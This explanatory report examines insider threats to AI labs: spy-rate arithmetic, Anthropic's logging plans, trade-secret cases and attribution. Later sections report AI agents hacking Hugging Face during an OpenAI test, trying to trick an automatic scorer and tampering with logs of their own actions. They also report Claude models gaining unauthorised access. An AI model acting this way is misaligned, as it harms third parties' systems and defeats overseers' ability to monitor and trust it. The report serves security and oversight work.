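| People with access | At least one, r = 0.5% | At least one, r = 1% | At least two, r = 0.5% | At least two, r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | Over 99.9% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
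| 200 | 63% | 87% | 26% | 60% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% | 9% | 26% |
| 20 | 10% | 18% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Cutting the number of people with access looks very effective here, especially when combined with a second approver. If 1,000 people have access, requiring a second approver hardly changes the odds of theft, because several of them are almost certainly compromised and could work together. A colluding pair is very unlikely if only 20 people have access.

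The protection also depends on who picks the approver. A spy who can choose any of 199 colleagues needs only one of them to be an accomplice. If the system assigns a colleague at random, the chance of getting another compromised person is 0.5 to 1 percent per request, under the same assumptions. Random assignment adds almost no burden, but the approver has to understand the request well enough to refuse a bad one.

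The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, because a state that has recruited one person knows that a second would be useful. If spies always came in pairs who knew each other, and the average rate stayed the same, the chance of at least one spy among 200 people would fall to between 39 and 63 percent. But the chance of at least two would be the same, compared with 26 to 60 percent if spies were independent. That is worse for a lab that relies on two-person approval and lets people choose their approver.

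### Why the rate is weak evidence

There is little evidence for the 0.5 percent rate. Dean calls it roughly consistent with the share of spies among the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, which would be about five people. Even if the comparison were perfect, a count that small would be consistent with a rate anywhere from roughly 0.16 to 1.2 percent. Among 200 people, the chance of at least one spy would then be between about 28 and 90 percent.

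The Manhattan Project is far from a perfect comparison. It was a secret government programme in wartime, and Soviet intelligence could draw on political sympathies that may have no equivalent in an AI lab today. But labs recruit internationally and have less power to vet people than a government does, which could make the rate of spying higher. The Manhattan Project may also have had spies historians don't know about.

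Dean also supports the forecast with anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. Dean reads the polls as showing that a spy or coerced person among 200 heavily scrutinised employees is plausible. Because the polls went into the estimate of 63 to 87 percent, they can't be used to confirm it. People who attend such workshops may be more worried about spies than their colleagues are.

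Finally, the rate concerns leaking research secrets, not stealing weights. Dean defines privileged staff as those who can see more than a tenth of the 20 most valuable kilobytes of information from the past month. Some people who would tell a foreign contact what was decided in a meeting would never try to steal weights, or would be unable to.

A lab still has to assume some rate when it plans. If the true rate were only 0.1 percent, a fifth of Dean's lower figure, the chance of at least one compromised person among 200 would still be 18 percent. That is too high to ignore when the weights cost billions of dollars, so the case for limiting access doesn't depend on the forecast being right. The arithmetic doesn't show, however, that any particular lab probably has a spy.

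### Anthropic's 2026 plan: log everything and let AI read it

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. It no longer sets out fixed lists of controls for future models.

Anthropic's plan relies heavily on detection. When AI can largely automate AI research, the company wants to have an "eyes on everything" state, in which it collects records of all critical development work in one place and uses AI to search them. The AI would look for security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders (both people and AI systems), and training data or methods that conflict with the published principles for Claude.

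Central records could help a lab spot patterns that separate teams might miss. An employee who requests access to the weights on Monday, changes a network setting on Wednesday and plugs in a storage device on Friday may look normal to three teams that each see only one of these actions. No security team can read everything that thousands of people and AI agents do in a day, so the plan depends on AI.

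Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), updated on 19 October 2026, gives a target date of 1 January 2027, though the heading commits the company only to "moving toward" this state. The company grades itself on the roadmap's public goals and can change them. In May it delayed a study of isolated networks by more than four months to free people for more general security improvements, and it doubted that such networks would be practical within a year or two. By October it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

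Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes related work that is further along, a working prototype that checks whether answers really come from a particular set of weights. Its purpose is to guard against attackers secretly altering a model after training, which an insider would be well placed to do. To build it, Anthropic began attaching digital signatures to all of its models' internal traffic. So far this has caught one harmless and extremely rare error. That shows the check can detect small irregularities, but it is little evidence of how well the check would work against someone trying to evade it.

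### Up to the chief executive

Anthropic's recommendation for the whole industry goes further than its own plan. Anthropic says that developers of AI this capable should be able to make a strong case that even malicious employees with the highest level of access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Developers would need internal rules of use, and enough compartmentalisation, controls or monitoring to stop people from getting around those rules. This applies to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO".

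An egress limit would not stop a chief executive from misusing a model inside the company or having someone secretly modify it. The executive would not need to steal the model to misuse it, because internal tools have fewer restrictions than public products and the company already has the computers to run it.

The person who runs the company is hard to monitor. A security team that reports to the chief executive may hesitate to investigate them, and the chief executive can usually replace the head of security. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Complaints about that officer must be able to reach a board member. The policy has no such requirement for complaints about the chief executive, though staff can choose among several recipients.

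In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi approves of extending protection against insiders to cover the chief executive but concludes that nothing in the new policy is a commitment. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It would delay development to meet them only in certain cases, for example if it had clear evidence of a lead over every competitor. The people excluded from the standard in 2025 are therefore covered in 2026 as part of a recommendation for more capable models.

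### Other plans lean more on prevention

RAND's scale doesn't sort insiders by access, so a lab that targets SL3 has to include the engineers who work with the weights among the insiders it defends against. Anthropic's ASL-3, which is easy to confuse with SL3, leaves them out.

The hardware cap in the draft SL5 standard is a strong form of prevention, because even an engineer with every password should be unable to lift the cap through software, whatever their motive. But people still have to load and carry the encrypted devices used for larger transfers, and hold the keys. Part of the insider problem therefore moves from the network to these people, and two-person rules would have to cover them as well.

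OpenAI's practice of refusing internet connections by default works similarly against an employee who tries to upload a file. It is less useful against an employee who can change the list of exceptions, so the lab has to protect that list as carefully as the weights.

None of these measures can keep research secrets from leaking, which is the subject of RAND's separate 2026 study. Dean compares one kilobyte of secrets a month with two terabytes of weights, a ratio of two billion, although the forecast's text gives about a million. Limiting who learns a secret is almost the only way to prevent a leak, and a leak may produce no event for a monitor to detect. Dean also expects cheap attacks to work, such as bribing an office cleaner with $5,000.

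### AI models as insiders

Labs now use their own models to write code, run experiments and operate internal tools, often with permissions like an engineer's. A running model can't automatically read the file that holds its weights, but it could copy the file if someone gave it access to the server that stores it or if it gained access without permission.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report considers eight ways in which a misaligned model, one acting against its developer's intentions, might cause a catastrophe. According to thezvi, they include the model copying itself out of the company to run on its own, running inside the company without permission, leaving a hidden weakness in code for a later model to use, and deliberately doing safety research badly.

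Events in 2026 made the concern less theoretical. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking part in security tests with some safeguards deliberately turned off, and a mistake in an outside firm's test environment had left them connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was meant to have internet access. These incidents involved other people's systems, not Claude's weights, and test conditions differ from ordinary work.

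thezvi points out that Anthropic discovered its three incidents only through a large review of old records, prompted by trouble at OpenAI. This is a fair reason to doubt that the company would notice a model copying its weights, though a transfer of terabytes past an egress limit should be much easier to notice than a visit to a website.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the company's checks on internal models into monitoring after the fact and measures that block an action. The blocking measures include weight security, review of code changes and sandboxes, which are closed environments where software can run without affecting anything outside. Blocking matters more for a model that might copy itself out, because the company treats that as irreversible and an alarm after the fact would come too late to contain it.

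The comparison with staff is useful for deciding permissions. A lab can give a model only the access its task requires, make it request more and have somebody else approve. In other respects the comparison breaks down:

- **Motive.** Money and grievances are poor guides to what a model will do. A model may act badly because of a flaw in its training, or because somebody has slipped it instructions. Dismissal and prison don't deter it in any way a security team can count on.
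- **Independence.** Two hundred employees are 200 different people, but 200 copies of a model share the same weights and probably the same flaws. The formula for at least one spy doesn't apply to them. If one copy would help to steal the weights in a given situation, most of the others might do so too.
- **Observation.** A lab can record everything a model reads and writes at work, and can place it in the same staged situation a thousand times to see what it does. It cannot do this to an engineer. The tests are less informative if the model recognises them as tests.

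The lack of independence is a problem for two-person approval. If one copy of a model writes a change and another copy reviews it, the second approval may only repeat the first copy's judgment. In 2025 Anthropic was already using Claude to help review routine code changes, mostly in less sensitive files, and the plan for central logs would have AI search for misconduct by AI. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and recommends that when AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers consider that AI may have manipulated much of the evidence. A model from a different family, or a person who checks a random sample, would be a better second reviewer.

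### What monitoring costs the people it watches

Spies are rare among employees, which makes them hard to find and makes most accusations wrong. Dean expected roughly 2,000 employees to have access to important secrets through 2026. As an illustration, a monitoring system might flag 80 percent of compromised staff and wrongly flag 2 percent of everyone else. If 1 percent of the 2,000 were compromised, the system would flag 16 of the 20 spies and about 40 innocent people. If 0.5 percent were compromised, it would flag 8 of the 10 spies and still about 40 innocent people, so about five out of six suspects would be innocent.

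A security team can handle 48 cases if it responds to a flag by quietly reviewing the records. If a flag leads to suspension, the system will harm many more loyal employees than spies. The errors may also fall more heavily on employees with family in a rival country, because they have more contact with it and a careless system could treat that contact as a warning sign. This would be unfair to employees the lab needs, and might make a few of them resentful enough to become a real risk.

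Whistleblowers are a particular difficulty because their activity can look like theft in a log. An employee who thinks the company is hiding a safety problem may open documents outside their project, save copies and write to a journalist or a regulator. The public depends on such people for some of what it knows about labs. In October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said that the companies were not being careful enough, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

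Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy, and the company added a route for informal questions in 2026. The policy also forbids retaliation and says the company will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. But comprehensive logs make anonymity difficult to preserve. If the logs show who opened the reporting form and when, anyone who can search them can identify who made the report. The lab would have to keep the reporting channel out of the central logs, or let only people outside the chain of management search those entries. It would also need to record the searches, since the staff who run the monitoring are insiders with unusually wide access.

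Restricting information has a similar drawback. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy called for sharing complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Version 3.4 guarantees the complete text only to a group of at least 200, and other staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explains that some of the material may be too sensitive to share more widely as the company grows. Yet it also relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version is misleading. Giving fewer employees the full report makes a leak a little less likely, but it also means fewer people can notice if the public version omits something.

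## How have insiders at technology companies been caught, and how late?

Court records show in unusual detail how a few technology companies found out about employees suspected of taking their secrets. The employers took between about two days and more than 19 months to notice. Only the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, has reached a verdict. The others rest on accusations by prosecutors or an employer.

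### Linwei Ding: 587 days at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, so he had authorised access to confidential designs. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied the contents of Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Over almost a year he uploaded more than 1,000 files about Google's AI chips, the machines built around them and the software that coordinates them.

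| Date | Event | Days since first upload |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | First upload | 0 |
| 13 June 2022 | The head of Rongshu, a Chinese startup, begins emailing Ding about a job as chief technology officer | 23 |
| 2 May 2023 | Last upload to the first account | 346 |
| 24 November 2023 | Ding pitches his own startup, Zhisuan, to investors in Beijing | 552 |
| 2 December 2023 | Ding uploads more files, to a second account | 560 |
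| 8 December 2023 | Ding tells a Google investigator that he has no plans to leave, and signs a statement that he has deleted everything | 566 |
| 26 December 2023 | Ding resigns | 584 |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the pitch and finds the older uploads | 587 |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches Ding's home | 595 |

Google's monitoring did detect the December upload within six days, but Ding said he wanted a record of his own work, and Google apparently did not search his older activity then. It did so three weeks later, after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive, though prosecutors did not explain how Google learned this. Google therefore discovered the main theft because Ding was looking for investors, and then used the logs to determine its extent.

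Ding's last upload to the first account was 241 days before Google searched for it, so the 90-day log retention common at other companies would have left no record of the main theft.

Google's systems were meant to alert the security team when an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another. On three days in December, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his American office while Ding was in China. Google's investigators discovered this from camera footage on about 29 December, and prosecutors mention no earlier alert.

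The FBI seized Ding's devices one day before his one-way flight to Beijing. A week later it searched his accounts and found the uploaded files. The FBI had secured the evidence but could not rule out other copies.

### What happened to the espionage charges

The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors later expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all 14 counts after deliberating for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

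Judge Vince Chhabria refused Ding a new trial in June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August, however, the judge threw out the espionage convictions and left the theft convictions in place. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his reasoning that the evidence could not prove Ding knew or intended, during the months of copying, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

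On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for the seriousness of the theft. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding in October. Ding is appealing his conviction.

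### What Google could have saved

A full search of Ding's records on 8 December would have shortened the delay by only 21 days, but those days mattered because he had not yet downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. He did that less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, so it was after he signed the statement. Before the download, Google might have been able to get a court to freeze the account, which was on Google's own cloud service.

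An alarm 17 days after the first upload would have come on 7 June 2022, before Rongshu's emails began and before most of the copying. It would still have come too late for some secrets, including a set of designs for the software that assigns work to Google's chips, which were stolen around 1 June according to the 2024 indictment.

### Xuechen Li: 17 days at xAI

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, hired Li in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. In xAI's *Complaint* (2025), the company accuses him of copying confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling his shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On his last day, 1 August, he signed a certificate that he had returned everything.

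xAI found the copying on 11 August in a routine review of logs from software designed to detect data theft. Li had deleted his system logs, renamed the files and compressed them, so the company's own records were essential. By xAI's account, he admitted all this in writing and in two meetings, with his lawyer present.

xAI had more trouble recovering the files. On the day it discovered the copying, it emailed Li to demand them, and Li changed the password to the main storage account. He later let xAI hold two laptops and a phone, and authorised a search of his accounts, but did not supply the new password, which his lawyer said he couldn't remember. Investigators also found accounts he had not disclosed. When xAI sued on 28 August, it still could not inspect the main storage account.

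The complaint is only xAI's version, but a court found xAI likely to succeed on its trade-secret claim when it issued a temporary restraining order against Li, according to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI files amended complaint against OpenAI*. In June 2026, a judge dismissed for the second time a separate suit accusing OpenAI of encouraging such thefts, and did not allow xAI to amend it again, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

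xAI caught Li after seventeen days, early enough to act before his planned start at OpenAI on 19 August. If an alarm had alerted the company within a week, while he still worked there, it could have withdrawn his access and questioned him before accepting his certificate.

### A recording device at OpenAI

The best-documented case of 2026 involves conversations rather than files. On 30 September, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recording device in a conference room that executives used. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it around 28 September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026), so detection took about two days. It is unclear why the team looked behind the television, so the discovery may have come from a routine sweep or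 luck.

Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, of planting a device at the company. OpenAI said it used its own AI models to understand the device and identify who planted it. On 5 October its staff found a second device in an unattended bag that also held Alfozan's wallet and identification. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026) reports that the company also put a camera in the conference room, which allegedly recorded him checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, three days before his one-way flight to Saudi Arabia.

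OpenAI recovered no files from the device's memory card. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the contents were encrypted and that it is not publicly known whether anyone has read them since. Earlier discovery could have protected at most two days of conversations. Alfozan's lawyer disputes the public account of the case and says the flight was booked in advance. Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with intercepting conversations but have not alleged that a foreign government directed him. A court has ordered him to stay in custody (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*).

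### Confronting a suspect too early

In February 2026 US prosecutors charged three engineers, Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor, with stealing secrets about processor security and cryptography from Google and other companies. Google's systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity, and the company cut off her access in August 2023. She then signed a statement that she had shared nothing outside the company. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* does not date the first transfer, so it does not show how long detection took.

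Prosecutors allege that she and Khosravi then looked up how to delete messages, kept using the files on their own devices and photographed hundreds of computer screens over several months. Photographing a screen leaves no trace in file-transfer logs. The arrests came about two and a half years after Google's alarm.

In all three cases where the employer confronted the suspect first, doing so allegedly gave the suspect time to hide or secure the stolen material. Ding downloaded his files after Google questioned him, and Li changed his password after xAI emailed him. OpenAI instead gathered evidence for nine days before the arrest. Waiting is also risky because a thief may pass the files on in the meantime, but a company can at least ask a court to freeze the known accounts before it contacts the suspect.

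| Case | Detection delay | What revealed it | What the company or police recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, uploads of 2022–23 | 587 days | News of his investor pitch, then logs | Devices and more than 1,000 files |
| Ding, upload of December 2023 | At most 6 days | Monitoring | At first only a signed statement |
| Li | 17 days | Routine review of logs | Some devices and accounts, but no access to the main one |
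| Alfozan | About 2 days | Search of a room, possibly by chance | Two devices, no files from the first one's card |
| Ghandali and Khosravi | Unknown | Monitoring | Unclear; prosecutors allege that they destroyed files |

### Code and designs, but no known theft of weights

None of these employees is known to have taken a frontier model's weights, and no well-known public case involves a lab's employee doing so. Ding took chip and software designs. xAI lists weights among its trade secrets, but its detailed account of Li's copying does not mention them. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, claimed Li had uploaded the company's "entire codebase", according to NTD's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Chinese Engineer, Who Joined Competitor OpenAI, for Theft*. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had taken weights. The closest case is the Mistral leak, which press reports blamed on an employee of an outside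 company that had received the model.

The delays in these cases may be a poor guide to how long the theft of weights would go unnoticed, because the stolen files were much smaller. Prosecutors said at trial that Ding had taken more than 2,000 pages. At three kilobytes of text per page, that is about six megabytes, and a 3.6-terabyte model is 600,000 times larger. PDFs take up more space than plain text, but these would still be far smaller than the model. A frontier model is too large to move through Apple Notes or photograph from a screen. An employee who uploaded the weights over the network would be much easier to notice than Ding was, but one who carried them out on a drive might not be.

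### How little three delays can establish

Three people's first known acts give delays of about 2, 17 and 587 days. Even if they were a random sample of insiders, there would be only a 75 percent chance that the median delay for all insiders was somewhere between 2 and 587 days. (The chance that all three fall on the same side of the median is 2 × 0.5³, or 25 percent.)

Mandiant's median of 122 days for North Korean IT workers falls within that range but, like the court records, covers only people who were eventually caught.

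### The insiders missing from the record

If Google had never heard about Ding's pitch in Beijing, it would have known only about his December upload. Its monitoring would have appeared to catch him within six days, even though it had missed a year of copying.

A company's average detection delay covers only the thefts it noticed, so it doesn't show how many it missed. Suppose that 100 insiders steal files, some by methods the company notices after 60 days on average and the rest by methods it never notices. Its records will show an average delay of 60 days whether 10 of the thieves used an undetectable method or 90 did.

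Even thefts that somebody will eventually discover can distort the record, because the slowest discoveries have not happened yet. Suppose that every theft has the same chance of discovery each day, with a true average delay of m. If investigators look back at thefts committed a time T ago, the average delay among those already discovered is

m − T / (e^(T/m) − 1)

With T set at three years, the formula gives these results:

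| True average delay | Share of thefts discovered so far | Average delay in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 10 months |
| 3 years | 63% | 15 months |
| 10 years | 26% | 17 months |

A tenfold increase in the true delay adds only seven months to the recorded delay, so a company that looked only at its solved cases could hardly tell whether its monitoring was good or terrible.

Cases that companies detect may also become public years later, or never. Google detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity in August 2023, but the charges became public only in February 2026. A company may dismiss an employee quietly, or prosecutors may lack the evidence to bring a case. The public record probably leaves out some thefts that companies noticed quickly as well as those they never noticed, so it isn't certain which way the record is biased overall.

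The insiders in these cases also did things that attract attention. Ding sought investors, and Li left for a competitor. An employee who copies weights for an intelligence service and stays in the same job may do neither. Frontier labs have most reason to fear this kind of insider, and these cases are least informative about them.

A lab can get better evidence by staging thefts itself. Because it knows when each test began, it can count the thefts its monitoring misses and measure how long it takes to detect the rest. If a method of copying escaped detection 10 percent of the time, the lab would have only about a 4 percent chance of catching it in every one of 30 independent tests. Detecting all 30 would therefore be good evidence against a miss rate that high, but only for the methods the testers thought to try.

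## How can a defender tell who took the weights?

Google and xAI knew whom to suspect as soon as they found the copying, because the files had gone through one employee's laptop or personal account. A lab that finds an unexplained transfer in its logs, or comes across a stolen model abroad, may have no suspect. It then has to establish which machine or account moved the weights, which person or group was using it, and who ordered the theft, if anyone did.

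A defender may answer one of these questions well and still not have a good answer to the next. For example, the evidence against Linwei Ding was enough to convict him of theft, but the judge found it insufficient for economic espionage.

### Attribution as a matter of degree

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty on three levels. Tactical work establishes how the intrusion happened. Operational work reconstructs the attack as a whole and profiles the attacker. Strategic work is about who was responsible, why they did it and what response makes sense. Finding the machine used in the theft is mostly tactical, identifying the group is mostly operational, and deciding who ordered it is strategic.

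Uncertainty tends to grow as investigators move from how the theft happened to who was behind it and why. They can often establish from forensic traces how an intruder got in, but rarely the motive, so they have to form rival explanations and test them. Rid and Buchanan make an exception for some crimes, since a wish for money is easier to recognise than a political aim. More technical detail does not necessarily help, because even a complete analysis of the thief's software may not show who paid for it.

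Attribution can start with a tip from an intelligence agency instead of a technical alarm. The agency may hear of an operation first and tell the victim where to look, and what the victim finds may change the agency's opinion of who was behind it.

Rid and Buchanan also point out that the effort put into attribution usually depends on the damage. A company that sees no obvious harm may ignore an intrusion or fix the flaw without asking who used it. Copying weights causes no obvious harm at first, so a lab would do well to decide beforehand to fully investigate any sign of it.

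In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff calls attribution tedious but argues that states have become better at it and that, contrary to common belief, it is known who is behind a lot of the significant activity. This is encouraging for a lab that can get a government's help, but it is less informative about operations that nobody has noticed.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

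| Evidence | Which machine or account? | Which person or group? | Who ordered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Usually | Only if nobody borrowed or stole the login | Almost never |
| Tools and infrastructure | Sometimes | By resemblance to earlier attacks | A weak hint |
| Forensic watermark | Which copy leaked | A shorter list of suspects | No |
| Intelligence sources | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes, and better than the rest |

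These ratings are rough judgements, and each kind of evidence can mislead in its own way.

**Access logs** show which account was used but not who used it. A hacker who steals an engineer's password will appear in the log under the engineer's name. Badge records have the same weakness. At Google, a colleague scanned Ding's badge while he was in China. Defenders are less likely to identify the wrong person if they compare records that one person would find hard to fake together, such as a login, door camera footage and a laptop's location.

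Logs also disappear sooner than other evidence, often after 90 days, and the oldest entries are the most likely to show how the intruder got in.

**Tools and infrastructure** include the thief's software, the flaws it exploits and the servers that control it. Investigators compare these with the ones used in earlier attacks. The comparison can fail because groups buy, steal and copy each other's tools. It can also fail because the last address in the victim's records may belong to an innocent third party whose machine the thief used as a relay.

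Several clues that point to the same group can look more convincing than they are. Suppose investigators start with a 20 percent suspicion of one group, then find software that is ten times as likely to turn up if that group is responsible as if somebody else is, which raises the probability to 71 percent. A control server that is equally strong evidence would raise it to 96 percent if the two clues are independent. But if anyone who copies the group's software also gets the server's address, the probability stays at 71 percent.

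Investigators could not report such figures as findings, because nobody knows the ratios. Rid and Buchanan warn that such formal models can give a false impression of precision. The calculation is useful mainly for prompting investigators to ask whether one act of deception could explain all the clues.

**A forensic watermark** is harder to fake, since a forger would need the lab's secret patterns. It identifies the leaked copy, and the lab then has to check its own records to see who had access to that copy. If 200 people can request access to the weights but only six requested it for that server while that copy was there, the lab has six people to look at first. The mark also narrows down the date of the theft, to within about a week if the server gets a freshly marked copy every week, but only to within six months if it keeps the same copy that long.

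A thief can also choose which copy to take. An insider who copies the weights from another team's server would direct suspicion at that team.

**Intelligence sources**, such as intercepted messages or an informant, are the most likely way to learn who ordered the theft. *Honing Cyber Attribution* explains that technical evidence is weak on this point because a state can delegate the work to people outside the government, and the usual technical methods can produce false positives. The paper proposes also assessing how inclined a particular state is to delegate. That is useful background, but it cannot establish what the state did in a specific case.

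Logs become less useful over time, but intelligence about who took the weights can improve, because a defector may come forward years later. Outsiders usually can't check this intelligence, because an agency that publishes an intercepted message may lose the ability to intercept the next one. Informants may also be lying or mistaken.

### An intruder nobody could name

In July 2026 an intruder broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The intrusion turned out to come from OpenAI, which was testing its own models' hacking abilities. The incident is an unusually well-documented case of attribution, although nobody is known to have stolen a frontier model's weights in it.

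Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before anyone had identified the source. The other dates come from Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's later report.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The intruder is active in Hugging Face's systems |
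| By 16 | Hugging Face detects the intrusion, announces it and reports it to law enforcement |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach affects its own data |
| 19 | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, through monitoring that uses AI to pick out real signals from security data. It then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Within hours, the agents had reconstructed what happened and in what order, listed the logins involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face correctly concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model was involved or who was running it.

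OpenAI (2026) wrote in its 21 July statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This fits the timeline, but the discovery came several days after Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion. The source remained unknown for nine days after the break-in began. The two companies' announcements came five days apart, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

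OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the Hugging Face breach to an OpenAI test by combining what each had found. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not realise its test was linked to the breach until it contacted Hugging Face about credentials exposed in its own investigation. Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done on its systems, and OpenAI had records of its agents' actions, but neither company had both sets of evidence.

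Tracing the connections backwards from Hugging Face would have been slower. OpenAI found that its models had used other people's accounts on four services, one as a relay and another to store data. A machine rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs served as a base for the attack. Hugging Face had to amend its report to make clear that nobody had compromised Modal's infrastructure (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). An investigator who stopped at the first outside address might have blamed Modal or its customer.

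Nine days is therefore an optimistic estimate of how long it would take to identify who stole a model's weights. OpenAI searched its detailed records and admitted what it found, which a foreign intelligence service would not do for its victim.

### Did the FBI hear of it before OpenAI knew?

Reuters, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI alerted it. Fox Business and others repeated the claim, but they relied on Reuters, so their reports add no evidence.

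Hugging Face's post of 16 July mentions a report to law enforcement, and OpenAI dates its evidence against its own agents to 20 July. Some law enforcement agency therefore knew about the intrusion at least four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

The agency was probably the FBI, but this is less certain. Hugging Face's post doesn't name the agency, and the FBI declined to comment. On 29 July, Forlini still listed whether and when the bureau learned of the attack as an open question. OpenAI said Reuters' story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any. One may be the date of first contact, which Reuters' sources put at around 20 July and OpenAI's report put at 17 July, though the earlier contact was an ordinary customer's inquiry.

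### Hacker, employee or AI system

OpenAI's alert of 19 July concerned unusual calls to identity systems, which check who is allowed to do what. The cause of such an alert could be an outside hacker with a stolen password, an employee exploring systems outside their job, or an AI agent using a login it had found. All three can leave the same traces on accounts and machines.

They also looked alike from Hugging Face's side. In its first post, Hugging Face considered two possible sources for the intruder's model, a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or a freely available model without restrictions. Both suggest a person with bad intentions, and the post didn't mention a company testing its own models. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote after OpenAI's announcement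 that they had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated. They were right, but sophistication quickly becomes a less useful clue as more people get access to capable models.

Knowing that an AI system did something also doesn't tell a defender who was behind it. An employee can instruct an agent to copy files, or a hacker can take control of one. In this case nobody seems to have ordered the attack. OpenAI is responsible for what happened because it set the test and ran it without its usual safeguards, but that doesn't show that anyone there intended it. Delangue said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

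AI systems are easier to investigate than human spies in one respect, because they often write out their reasoning. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, received about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI and could look up the reasons the agents gave for joining the attack.

OpenAI had access to its own models' records but still got their motive partly wrong at first. In July it thought the models had been trying to steal the answers to their test. The transcripts led to a different explanation. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already produce answers by cheating, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

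Agents can also tamper with the logs of their own actions. METR and Redwood found that the agents had put a lot of effort into doing this. They were trying to fool the scorer, but the same changes could mislead a security team. A lab needs to write these logs to a place its agents cannot reach, and to give each agent its own login. If agents share an engineer's login, investigators cannot tell from the log whether the engineer or an agent acted.

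### Six firms accused of distillation

OpenAI confirmed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion within days. The American accusation of mass distillation in September 2026 is harder to settle because the accused companies have confirmed nothing.

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accuse six firms of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The details in the table come from The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

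| Firm | What the agencies say it targeted | When |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Claude and GPT | From mid-2025 |
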